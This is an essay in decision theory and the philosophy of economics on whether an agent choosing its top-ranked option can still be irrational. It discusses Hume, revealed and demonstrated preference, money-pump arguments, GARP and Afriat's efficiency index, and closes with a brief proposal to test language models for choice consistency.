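# Whether an agent that satisfies its preferences can be irrational when its preferences and options are held fixed

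## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and decision theorists usually call an agent rational if it ranks its options and takes one that it ranks highest. They put few conditions on the ranking and mostly do not ask where it came from. If nobody may question the agent's ranking or its options, nothing seems irrational about an agent that takes the option it ranks highest. Yet people often call someone irrational while granting that he did what he most felt like doing.

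Take a man who says he wants to stop drinking and who buys a drink in the same bar every evening. He has two options, to drink and to go home. Many people would call his behaviour irrational. The argument against them runs like this:

1. Each evening the man takes the option that he ranks highest among those open to him.
2. His ranking is fixed.
3. His set of options is fixed.
4. A ranking and a set of options together settle which option comes highest. So, with both fixed, his act is fixed too.
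5. Anyone who criticises the act must therefore want him to have had another ranking or another set of options.
6. But 2 and 3 put both of these beyond question, so nothing remains to criticise.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Step 5 depends on premise 1, that the man takes his highest-ranked option. Someone who doubts this can ask him to act on the ranking he has, without changing the ranking or the options. Step 6 depends on the word "fixed", which can mean either constant or above criticism. A doctor calculating a dose for a patient with a temperature of 40 degrees holds the temperature constant, but the patient still has a fever. Similarly, one can hold the man's ranking constant, ask what he should do given that ranking, and still think the ranking is bad. Getting from "constant" to "above criticism" requires the further claim that no preference is irrational, and David Hume is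 usually cited in support of it.

### Options, outcomes and preferences

An *option* is something the agent can do in the situation. A *menu*, or option set, is all the options open to the agent at one choice. The man's menu is {drink, go home}. If he could also order lemonade, his menu would be {drink, lemonade, go home}, and he would face a different choice even if he chose the same thing.

An *outcome* is what results from an option. Drinking might lead to a pleasant hour and a bad morning, while going home might lead to a dull hour and a good morning. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, follows Kenneth Arrow in requiring that an outcome's description include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman can't rank a cup of coffee against a bottle of beer without more detail, because he would want the coffee at seven in the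 morning with his cereal and the beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or to build a shelter. Philosophers disagree about how much of this detail a theory should include.

A *preference* is a ranking of two things. Economists write x ≻ y when the agent prefers x to y, x ∼ y when the agent is indifferent between them, and x ≽ y when either holds, meaning the agent ranks x at least as high as y. When the man in the bar says "I want to stop drinking", he states a want without ranking it against an alternative, and a person can want two incompatible things without being confused. To treat his remark as a preference, we have to restate it as something like "I prefer going home to drinking", which is a stronger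 claim that he may not have meant.

Two conditions on preferences recur throughout the subject. *Completeness* requires that for any two things, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person violates it if they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then it ranks x at least as high as z. For example, a person who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

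Hausman accepts transitivity as a requirement of rationality, but not completeness. He sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some pair of alternatives. He treats completeness as a condition for the theory to apply, since a person who cannot compare two things cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. Step 4 of the argument tacitly uses both conditions. If somebody prefers cherries to blueberries, blueberries to strawberries and strawberries to cherries, and is offered a bowl of each, no option ranks highest, so her preferences do not determine a choice.

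When preferences over a finite list are complete and transitive, we can represent them with numbers. In Hausman's illustration, Jill writes the alternatives on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher rows and ties on the same row. Suppose bread is on the top row, a banana and a pineapple share the next, and an apple is last. Any numbers that rise with the rows will do, such as 3, 2, 2, 1 or 900, 7, 7, −4. Such an assignment is an *ordinal utility* function, which means that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The numbers represent only the order. The banana has a higher number than the apple because Jill prefers it, so its higher utility is not her reason for choosing it, and the rows don't show what her reason is. "He maximised his utility" therefore means only that he ranked no available option above the one he chose.

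A *choice function* assigns to each menu S the options C(S) that the agent would be willing to take from it. If the shop has run out of bread, Jill's menu is {banana, pineapple, apple}, and C of that menu is {banana, pineapple}, because she would take either. If the shop has only {pineapple, apple}, it is {pineapple}. For the man in the bar, C({drink, go home}) = {drink}. A choice function does not describe what the agent feels or thinks. Ties like Jill's also require a small change to step 4, since a ranking with a tie at the top narrows the act down to the tied options without picking one. The change does not help the man's critics, who object to his drinking and would not be satisfied to hear that either option was acceptable.

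### Whether the first premise can be false

According to Premise 1, the man takes the option he ranks highest. Whether that could be false depends on what a preference is, which has two main readings in the literature. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish treating preferences as re-descriptions of patterns in behaviour from treating them as real psychological phenomena, which exist as much as electrons do, though nobody observes them directly.

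On the first reading, a preference is a disposition to choose. If the man prefers drinking to going home, that means he drinks, or would drink, when he could do either. Premise 1 becomes the claim that he takes what he is disposed to take, which is true by definition, apart from accidental slips. Neither his evenings in the bar nor anything he says about wanting to stop could count against it. This reading underlies revealed preference theory, which grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference in terms of choice.

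Now suppose that a preference is a state of mind. Dietrich and List explain why Franz leaves his office for Starbucks by citing his preference for coffee and his belief that Starbucks has coffee and the office has none. His preference is distinct from the walk to Starbucks and helps cause it. Premise 1 then becomes an empirical claim about a connection between a person's mind and conduct, which can fail.

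How easily the link between preference and choice can break depends on what the state of mind includes. Hausman holds that preferences are states of mind, yet on his account the link hardly ever fails. He takes preferences in economics to be *total* evaluations, which cover everything that influences choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Ordinary speakers might say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. Economists would say that, given her promise, she preferred to stay at home. Hausman calls the link a modelling decision more than a requirement of rationality, and observes that only random errors violate it when preferences are this inclusive. So the critic of the drinker must do more than insist that preferences are mental. Premise 1 may be false every night if the man's ranking is his considered view of which evening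 would be better, but it is about as secure as it was under the first reading if his ranking includes his craving at six in the evening and everything else that motivates him.

Beliefs are a problem for the premise under any reading. In Hausman's example, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead, does not know that she has taken a potion, and poisons himself. He could have eloped with her, which he much preferred to death, but he did not know that he could. The usual repair is to say that agents choose the highest-ranked of the options they *believe* to be open. This is a difficulty for anyone who hoped to define preference by choice alone, because the observer must now know what Romeo thought before saying what he chose between. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that the description of the options has to draw on the agent's beliefs, but argues that preference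 itself can keep its behavioural meaning.

### Hume's scratched finger

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Reason, for Hume, is concerned with truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, and the world may not be that way. A passion, he thought, doesn't represent anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. Since a passion doesn't represent anything, it cannot be false, and so it cannot conflict with reason.

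Hume allows two exceptions. A passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a person fears a burglar who is not there. Or the agent may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not produce the end. Better information can correct both mistakes. For example, Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that it is not. He adds that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the accompanying judgment is unreasonable rather than the passion.

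Hume adds in the same paragraph that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. This is closer to the case of the man in the bar. If he admits that going home would be better for him, is not mistaken about what the drink will do, and wants the drink more, then on Hume's account his understanding can neither justify nor condemn him. This may be hard to believe, but it supplies the reason step 6 lacked for treating a constant ranking as above criticism.

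Hume's followers disagree about how far to take it. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls anyone a Humean who believes that no preference can be irrational, and then separates two kinds. The *extreme Humean* stops there: no preference is irrational and neither is any combination of preferences. The *moderate Humean* agrees about single preferences but holds that some sets of preferences are ones a person cannot rationally have together. Broome lists two sorts of constraint that moderates accept. One, which he credits to Hume himself, connects means with ends. If A leads to one result and B to another, and a person prefers A's result and has no preference between A and B in themselves, then it is irrational for that person to prefer B to A. The other is consistency, of which transitivity is the standard example. (Broome himself is no Humean, and argues that the moderate position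 gives way to the extreme one once outcomes may be described finely enough.)

The moderate position is more familiar in practice. In *What's Special about Humeanism*, Hubin says that Humeanism can fairly be called the theory to beat, and that some form of it seems to underlie the prevailing accounts of rationality in the social sciences and in decision and game theory. Those accounts include axioms such as transitivity, and an extreme Humean would not accept any axioms as standards of rationality.

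Moderate Humeanism, though, gives little additional basis for calling the drinker irrational. Its constraint on means and ends applies only if he has no preference between drinking and going home in themselves, and presumably he likes drinking. His behavior on a single evening also cannot violate the consistency requirements. A strict ranking of two options cannot violate transitivity, which needs three, and one choice from one menu cannot be inconsistent with itself. To call him irrational, a moderate Humean would need to know more about him, such as what he does on other evenings or when other drinks are on offer.

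### Where criticism could still enter

The argument leaves at least five openings, and they do not all attack the same step.

- The man may have a false belief. Perhaps he drinks because he thinks it helps him sleep, when in fact it wakes him at four. Hume permits this criticism, although he would direct it at the belief and leave the wish for sleep alone.
- His act may part company with his ranking. He ranks going home above drinking and drinks anyway. This is a denial of premise 1, so it is available only to someone who takes preference to be a state of mind, and one narrow enough that not everything which moves him counts as part of it.
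- His choices may clash with one another. Suppose that he will only drink when the menu is {drink, go home}, and will only go home when the bar adds lemonade. The first choice requires drinking to rank above going home and the second requires the reverse, so no single ranking of the three options yields both. Each evening looks faultless taken alone.
- The content of his ranking may be at fault. Perhaps nobody could have good reason to rank an hour in that bar above his health and his marriage, however steadily he does so. A critic who says this accepts that the ranking stays constant and rejects Hume's claim that it is therefore in order.
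- Somebody may be wrong about his options. The man may not know about the lemonade, as Romeo did not know about Juliet. Or the observer who wrote down {drink, go home} may have listed something that the man, at six o'clock and with the craving on him, could not actually do.

The same evening can often fit more than one of these descriptions. A critic says that the man ranks home above the bar but fails to act accordingly. An economist who infers preferences from choices replies that the man evidently ranks the bar higher, and that his talk of stopping doesn't reflect his preferences. They agree about what he drank, what he spent and which two options he had.

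## The view that behaviour always satisfies the agent's preferences

The economist who says that the man in the bar evidently ranks drinking higher is relying on the doctrine that people cannot choose against their preferences. Those who hold this doctrine disagree about why. Samuelson's followers define preference by choice, while economists of the Austrian school treat a preference as a real motive that only action can reveal.

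### Samuelson's programme

By the 1930s economists explained what consumers buy with an ordinal ranking, like Jill's rows. Samuelson objected that nobody could observe such a ranking. His 1938 paper aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis", and *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts what became of the project. Ordinal utility theory restricts a consumer's demand function, which gives the amount of each good she buys at given prices and a given budget. Samuelson tried to derive the same restrictions from conditions on her choices alone. He derived some of them, and Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 with a stronger condition. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. The project to remove utility had thus produced tools for calculating it, which economists now use to predict what people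 will choose from menus they have not yet faced.

A shopper whose purchases are inconsistent violates Samuelson's conditions, so Samuelson's theory does not imply that behaviour always satisfies preference. To reach that conclusion, an economist has to add the claim that a preference is only a disposition to choose. Beck distinguishes this claim from the research programme and from the view that economists should consider no evidence except choices. He calls it a narrow behaviourism because it applies only to preferences in economics. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean to describe her state of mind, provided she remembers that she uses the word differently in economics.

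According to Beck, the most notorious supporters of this view are Gul and Pesendorfer. Their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) opposed colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and neuroscience into economics. They did not object to economists taking ideas for their models from psychology, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. But they argued that a discovery about the brain cannot contradict a model that is only about choices. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the essay for Econlib (2006), found this part sensible, and compared the opposite view to claiming that a study of cats disproves a theorem about prime numbers. He complained, however, that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that they also misdescribe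 economics, which already uses evidence other than choices because no choice procedure can reach some of its content. It is possible to reject their view without explaining behaviour by brain processes instead, as Dietrich and List do in defending preferences as real states of mind.

### Mises and Rothbard on action

Austrian economists reached a similar conclusion without Samuelson's definition. In *Human Action* (1949), Ludwig von Mises holds that human action is always rational, so the phrase "rational action" is redundant and economists should drop it. He reasons that to act is to try to satisfy some desire. In his view, critics who call someone else's aims irrational are either saying what they would aim at in that person's place or telling that person what to want.

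Mises says the same about mistakes. Doctors a hundred years before him treated cancer by methods that later doctors rejected. They were badly informed and their methods were inefficient, but Mises considers them as rational as their successors because they did their best to reach a goal. Hume would at least have called their judgment unreasonable. Mises contrasts action with reflexes, such as the body's defence against a poison, which the will does not control. So if the man in the bar drinks in order to sleep and then wakes at four, he has acted rationally, though he chose poor means. His drinking would fall outside the theory only if it were a reflex.

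Murray Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, named the idea *demonstrated preference*. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, we can deduce that he preferred the concert. Rothbard gives little weight to questionnaires, because people who answer them are not facing the choice and may not tell the truth. He would presumably discount the drinker's remarks about stopping for the same reasons.

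Alan Sweezy had objected to this line of thought. He argued that Irving Fisher's sentence "each individual acts as he desires" amounts to "each individual acts as he acts", because we discover the desires only through the acts. Rothbard replied that people, unlike stones and planets, act for ends. We can know that some desire lies behind an action and still need the action to find out which desire it was. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that people always act on the desire they rank highest. The drinker's critics agree that he had a motive for ordering the drink, but they doubt that what moved him was also what he ranked highest.

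Rothbard rejected behaviourism too, because it leaves out motives altogether. The Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference* likewise denies that the doctrine is about the meaning of the word "preference", and limits it to the options a person faces at a particular time. A correspondent had raised the case of a prude who would most like a free market plus a ban on pornography, but has no way to choose that combination. The article replies that demonstrated preference does not cover rankings of possible states of affairs. Under this restriction, the doctrine still applies to the drinker, since he can go home, but it does not cover which sort of life he would rank higher.

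### Voldemort's preferences

People who argue about fictional characters often take a similar view. For example, Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, can be defended against the many readers who call him irrational. These readers say that he could have sent a minion to kill Harry, and that he could have been immortal if he had hidden in a cave and left everyone alone. The defence is that they treat survival as his chief end, when he wants power and would have had no reason to sell his soul for it and then live as a hermit. His preferences are extreme, but his behaviour serves them. Calling the preferences themselves irrational would mean that somebody's tastes can be objectively wrong.

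The distinction between irrational behaviour and extreme preferences is useful, but it requires some way of knowing what Voldemort prefers apart from the act in dispute. His defender says that hiding would have been irrational for him. But if choices alone revealed preferences and he had hidden, the defender would have had to conclude that he preferred hiding. In practice the defender relies on everything else that Voldemort does and says in the novels.

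Critics of the defence also point out that people do things they would not endorse on reflection. Calling all of these actions "revealed preferences" ignores how people form their preferences, which is harder to observe than what they do. What a person wants may also depend on when and how they are asked, in which case there may be no single ranking for their behaviour to reveal.

### Why some ranking fits any single choice

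All these versions draw support from the mathematical fact that any option an agent chooses ranks highest in some complete and transitive ranking of the menu. Suppose an agent chooses option x from a menu S. Let u(x) = 1, and let u(y) = 0 for every other option y. On Jill's lined paper, x goes on the top row and every other option goes on the row below. This ranking is complete and transitive, and x ranks highest in S. The proof works for any x, however strange the choice, so it applies equally to a man who drinks and a man who goes home.

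A single ranking, on which the agent is indifferent between all options, fits every possible history of choices. Let u(y) = 0 for every option y on every menu. Then whatever the agent picks, and however often, he never passes over an option that he ranked higher.

A theorist can exclude total indifference by asking for a closer fit. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, says that a choice function arises from optimisation if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, for every menu S in question,

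C(S) = {x in S : x ≽ y for every y in S}.

The options the agent is willing to take must be exactly those it ranks highest. Total indifference then fits only an agent who would take anything from any menu, so it doesn't fit a man who would drink but would not go home. For a single menu S, we can still meet the requirement by ranking all the options the agent is willing to take, C(S), equally at the top and everything else below them. The requirement can fail only when we compare choices from two or more menus.

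If every possible act satisfies the agent's preferences, we learn nothing about the drinker from being told that his act satisfied his preferences, and it cannot count in his favour. Mises more or less accepts this, which is why he wanted to drop the phrase "rational action". Someone who cites the doctrine in the drinker's defence usually also means that he did well by his own standards, which is praise only if he could have fallen short of them.

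Mises imagines an opponent who acts erratically only to refute the claim that no action is irrational. He answers that this person has a peculiar goal, the refutation, and has chosen an unsuitable means to it. Mises could have given this answer whatever the opponent did, so the opponent's behaviour could not have counted as evidence against the claim.

A ranking can also fit a choice without being one that the agent used. Mongin observes that economists tend to worry about whether a utility function exists and to take for granted that the agent maximises it. That assumption does not follow from the mathematics. We can use the man's order to construct a ranking with drinking at the top without learning whether he ranked anything.

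### What the chooser believed

Hausman's Romeo example already showed that an observer can infer preferences from choices only by knowing the chooser's beliefs. Romeo's suicide would be equally consistent with his knowing that Juliet was alive and preferring death. Beck borrows another example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will probably be wrong about what he eats next.

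A behaviourist who defines preferences by behaviour cannot define beliefs that way too, because we can infer what people believe from what they do only if we already know what they want. She can instead count beliefs among the circumstances of the choice, so that to prefer falafel to kebab is to choose falafel in circumstances that include believing it to be falafel. She can add, as Christopher Clarke does, that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so ordinary ideas about how wants and beliefs combine do not settle what it means. Francesco Guala objects that including beliefs in the circumstances brings back the psychological concepts the behaviourist set out to remove.

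Thoma accepts the charge and tries to limit the damage. She proposes two conditions on how an economist describes an agent's options:

1. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent with each other.
2. The description must include a feature that the agent perceives whenever believing it present or absent would, in some situation, change her choice.

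If Sam would leave the spoon alone on learning that it held wasabi, the economist must describe his option as eating avocado cream. She needs to know something about Sam's beliefs, but not what attracts him to avocado.

Beck asks why some features change Sam's choice and others do not. The natural explanation is that Sam's preferences are sensitive to wasabi but not to, say, the colour of the spoon. If so, Thoma's second condition picks out exactly the features that his motives respond to, and she has only renamed information about his preferences. Thoma's best reply is probably that an economist can apply the condition without this explanation. The economist can vary what Sam believes and watch whether his choice changes, while staying neutral about why. A behaviourist about economics can accept that something in Sam must account for the pattern, but she has given up the original hope of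 working from choices alone.

### Whether such preferences explain anything

If a preference is only a pattern in choices, "he drank because he preferred to" seems to mean that he drank because he drank. Kate Vredenburgh responds to this objection using the interventionist account of causation, which says that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Ascribing a preference then means making claims of the form "in context K the agent chooses x", and an intervention on the context would change the choice.

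Beck first examines a bolder version, in which one choice causes another. Under standard expected utility theory, a woman who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss that pays coffee on heads and nothing on tails to one that pays tea on heads and nothing on tails. Suppose somebody interferes only with her first choice, for instance by guiding her hand to the tea. Whatever goes on in her head still favours coffee, so presumably she will still take the gamble on coffee. To change both choices, one would have to change whatever causes both, which Beck takes to be her preference.

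Beck argues against the version with contexts using Guala's example of two men, Tony and Vince, who both decline to contribute to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks that nobody else will give money, and he regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would not pay even if everyone else did. A behaviourist can include Tony's expectations in the context and say that the two men choose in different contexts. But Tony's regret is already evidence, before anyone makes another choice, that he would contribute if his neighbours did. Beck thinks it is evidence because it reflects his motives. The behaviourist can reply that regret helps her predict hypothetical choices. Beck grants this, but doubts that the behaviourist can justify the prediction without assuming that regret reflects motives.

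Thoma argues that the rival view also has problems. She describes a woman who drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea on another day to keep calm for an important meeting. Her options can be ranked consistently only if their descriptions mention meetings. Yet on the ordinary day she just likes coffee, and forms no attitude to drinking coffee on a day without meetings. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economists' models are too detailed to be states of mind that people actually form. Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious. He would identify the preference with the whole mechanism that leads the woman to drink coffee on one day and tea on the other. An economist who ascribes this mechanism to her rules out others, such as one that would lead her to drink coffee every day, and so makes a claim about what causes her choices.

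Beck seems to have the stronger argument about explanation, but even if he is right, that would not help the drinker's critics much. He himself notes that if preferences are total evaluations, as Hausman thinks, then people with true beliefs choose what they prefer almost by definition, which leaves premise 1 as safe as before.

### Whether optimising is enough for rationality

Suppose premise 1 is true and people always take the option they rank highest. Even most critics of the optimising model grant that this would be one way of being rational. Mongin doubts it, because finding the best option takes time and other resources. An agent who ignores this may use more resources on the search than it is worth, but taking them into account creates a new optimisation problem, which takes further resources to solve.

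His example is a firm that decides how much labour to hire. Let U(e, d) be its profit from decision d when the wage is e. Ordinary optimisation requires a rule r that gives, for each wage, the decision with the highest profit. But the firm has to pay programmers to work the rule out, at a cost C(e, r). Once it counts that cost, it should look at each wage for the rule that maximises

U(e, r(e)) − C(e, r).

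Mongin assumes that a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it contains. Suppose a firm does best with 20 workers at a low wage and 10 at a high one. The rule "20 if the wage is low, 10 if it is high" costs more than the flat rule "20". When the wage is low, both rules earn the same profit before their own costs are subtracted, so the flat rule is better. But the firm has to work out which flat rule goes with which wage, and that takes another two-case rule with its own cost. That rule raises the same problem, and so does each one after it. In this simple case the firm hires the same number of workers at every level, but it never reaches a method that is still best once it counts the cost of finding it.

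Mongin does not claim to have proved an impossibility theorem. Some regresses settle after a few levels, and this one depends on his assumptions about costs. Defenders of optimisation reply that every principle of decision leads to a regress. Mongin answers that an agent can follow a routine such as "optimise up to some level and then stop recalculating", which does settle, but that such an agent is no longer strictly an optimiser. Economists may also say that people only behave *as if* they optimised, without doing the calculations. He thinks this moves the difficulty to the economist, who must explain what becomes of the higher-level costs in her theory.

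The regress hardly matters for the man in the bar, since he can compare two familiar options with almost no calculation. But it does give a reason to doubt the general inference from "he took the option he ranked highest" to "he was rational".

### Constancy and consistency

"Held fixed" can mean fixed for an instant or fixed for weeks. Rothbard accused Samuelson's followers of confusing two properties that match these two meanings. *Consistency*, his name for transitivity, means that a ranking doesn't conflict with itself at a given time. *Constancy* means that the ranking stays the same over time. Rothbard allows that inconsistency might be called irrational, but he sees nothing irrational in a change of values. A child who prefers sweets and grows into an adult who prefers savoury food has not made a mistake. Samuelson's followers still need constancy because they infer a single ranking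 from purchases made on different days.

Mises had used the same idea to deny that cyclic choices reveal cyclic preferences. Suppose a man takes a over b, later b over c, and later c over a. No two acts of one person happen at the same instant, so for Mises the three choices show only that his valuations can change. He also refuses to judge today's act by yesterday's plan. A stock speculator who drops his plan when prices move is still trying to make a profit, and it would be foolish to stick to the plan for its own sake. On this view, the drinker's resolution at breakfast is not a standard for judging what he does at six.

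Rothbard's concession about inconsistency has little practical effect, because a single choice cannot reveal a cycle and the man's ranking may have changed by the time he makes his second choice. The Mises Institute accepts this consequence. Austrians consider a single choice at a single moment, so they do not assume that preferences are transitive, and the question of whether intransitive preferences are irrational does not arise for them.

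No observed behaviour could refute this defence, but it depends on letting the ranking change, and the puzzle about the drinker stipulates that his ranking is fixed. If it is fixed only for the instant in which he orders, there is only one choice to explain, and some ranking will fit it. If it is fixed all week, a change of mind cannot explain a conflict between his choices on two evenings. If on Monday he is willing only to drink, and on Tuesday, after the bar has added lemonade, he is willing only to go home, Mises would say that his valuations had changed. But if his ranking stayed the same, and drinking and going home count as the same outcomes on both evenings, no ranking fits both choices.

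## The view that irrationality is a fault in the pattern of choices

Moderate Humeans think the man is irrational because his choice on Tuesday, after the bar had added lemonade, conflicts with his choice on Monday. A critic can object to this pair of choices without objecting to either one alone or having a view on whether drinking is bad for him. The argument in his defence assumed that he ranked some option highest. If his choices fit no ranking, he cannot defend them by saying that he took what he ranked highest.

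An agent whose choices don't fit a utility function might still ask why he should care, since that failure doesn't hurt. The usual answer is that people with inconsistent preferences can lose things they themselves value.

### Money pumps

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a job candidate whose preferences go round in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with prices. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

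- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case she would take a $500 pay cut for the higher rank. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can repeat the same trades.

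Such preferences can arise in ordinary ways. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers the smaller amount. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

The dean's scheme works on somebody who treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the candidate knows that all three offers are coming. If she ever holds B, she will pay to swap it for A, so if she accepts B at the second offer, she will end up with A again, $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20. So at the first offer she is choosing between keeping A for nothing and getting C for $20. She takes C, which means she pays only once and gets a contract she prefers to the one she had.

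Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean announces the whole procedure in advance:

1. He asks for $20, in return for which she keeps A and he makes no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C at no charge.

The candidate again reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. So if she refuses to pay, she will end up with B. She prefers A to B, and we can assume that she still does when A costs $20, so she pays. She does this even though she knew from the start that she could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

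Gustafsson grants that paying seems rational given her preferences. He objects to the cycle in those preferences, because it prevents her from refusing every offer. It doesn't matter to him that few deans behave like this, because he assumes that a person's rationality can't depend on her situation. On this assumption, a set of preferences that would force her to act irrationally in one possible situation is irrational in every situation.

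### Keeping what one has

Mandler (2025) replies in *The Rationality of Choice* that people can avoid harm without complete or transitive preferences. They need only keep what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better.

Suppose a woman can't rank a university post against a job in industry. A $100 raise at the university wouldn't settle the matter, though she would prefer the post with the raise to the post without it. She would turn down the industry job if she had the post, and turn down the post with the raise if she had the industry job. She would also swap the post for the post with the raise. An economist who infers her preferences from these choices will find a cycle: post over industry job, industry job over post with raise, post with raise over post. Yet nobody can use this cycle to pump money out of her. She swaps only for something she judges better, so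 no series of offers can leave her with something she judges worse than what she began with.

Mandler thinks this explains several habits that behavioural economists count as anomalies, including the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, gives a similar account of this effect and extends it to the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to persist with something because they have already invested in it.

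Gustafsson discusses someone who can't compare B with either A or a slightly worse version of A. She might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off with nothing in return. But he accepts that nothing forces her to make these swaps, which makes them an implausible way to exploit her. Under Mandler's rule, she would refuse the first swap.

Mandler's rule protects only people whose judgements have gaps, so it doesn't protect the dean's candidate. She judges C better than A, B better than C and A better than B, so each of the dean's first three offers looks to her like a clear improvement. The rule could help her only if she gave up one of those judgements or began to doubt that the improvements were clear. Mandler therefore has a good defence of intransitive choices and incomplete judgements, but not of cyclic judgements like hers.

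### What purchases can show

Economists usually look for inconsistency in what people buy. For example, a shopper might have $10 a week to spend on apples and loaves of bread. The pair (2, 4) stands for two apples and four loaves.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |

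In week 1 she could have bought (4, 2) for $8 and spent the other $2 on a third loaf, making (4, 3). She bought (2, 4) instead, so if she was maximising a utility function u, then u(2, 4) ≥ u(4, 3). If she always prefers more of the goods to less, then u(4, 3) > u(4, 2), so u(2, 4) > u(4, 2). In week 2 she could have bought (2, 4) for $8 and a third apple for $2, making (3, 4). She bought (4, 2), so u(4, 2) ≥ u(3, 4) > u(2, 4). Each of the bundles she bought would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. Total indifference, which fits every other history of choices, can't explain this one, because somebody who prefers more of the goods to less isn't indifferent between (4, 2) and (4, 3).

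The general rule she has broken is the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP. A person reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if she buys x when y costs no more than she spends. If she reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, she also reveals one for x over z, and so on along longer chains. Under GARP, a person who has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or along a chain, must never buy y when x costs less than she spends. In week 1 our shopper revealed a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), but in week 2 she bought (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost only $8, less than she spent.

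Afriat's theorem says that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that values more of the goods makes every purchase the best she could afford. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, also gives the theorem as a set of inequalities that a computer can check. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when we can find a utility number uₜ for each purchase xₜ, and a positive number λₜ (roughly, what an extra dollar was worth to her then), such that for every pair of purchases s and t

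uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ at the prices of t. For our shopper this means that

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂.

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for any positive λ₁ and λ₂.

GARP tests only whether her choices are consistent. Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure how far they fall short of consistency. For a given fraction e, she counts as having turned down a bundle only if it cost no more than e times what she spent. If e is 0.9, the threshold is $9. The other bundle, at $8, is still below it each week, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the threshold is $8. The other bundle then costs exactly the threshold rather than less, so her choices no longer violate GARP. Her index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears, which is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1.

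The index can miss a violation of GARP. If the other bundle had cost exactly $10 in week 1, our shopper would still have violated GARP, but her index would have been 1, because any e below 1 would have removed that week's comparison. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random. He also notes that Federico Echenique has raised concerns about how economists usually interpret the index.

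GARP does not restrict what people want. A man who spends his whole budget on gin every week, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score. So would the man in the bar if he drank every evening regardless of the price or what else was on the menu.

### Coherence in language models

Andrews wants to use these tests to evaluate and train language models. An experimenter can invent thousands of budgets, ask the model to spend them, and compute its efficiency index without judging whether the answers are good. Because Afriat's theorem holds in both directions, a model whose answers satisfy GARP has passed every test of utility maximisation that can be run on those answers.

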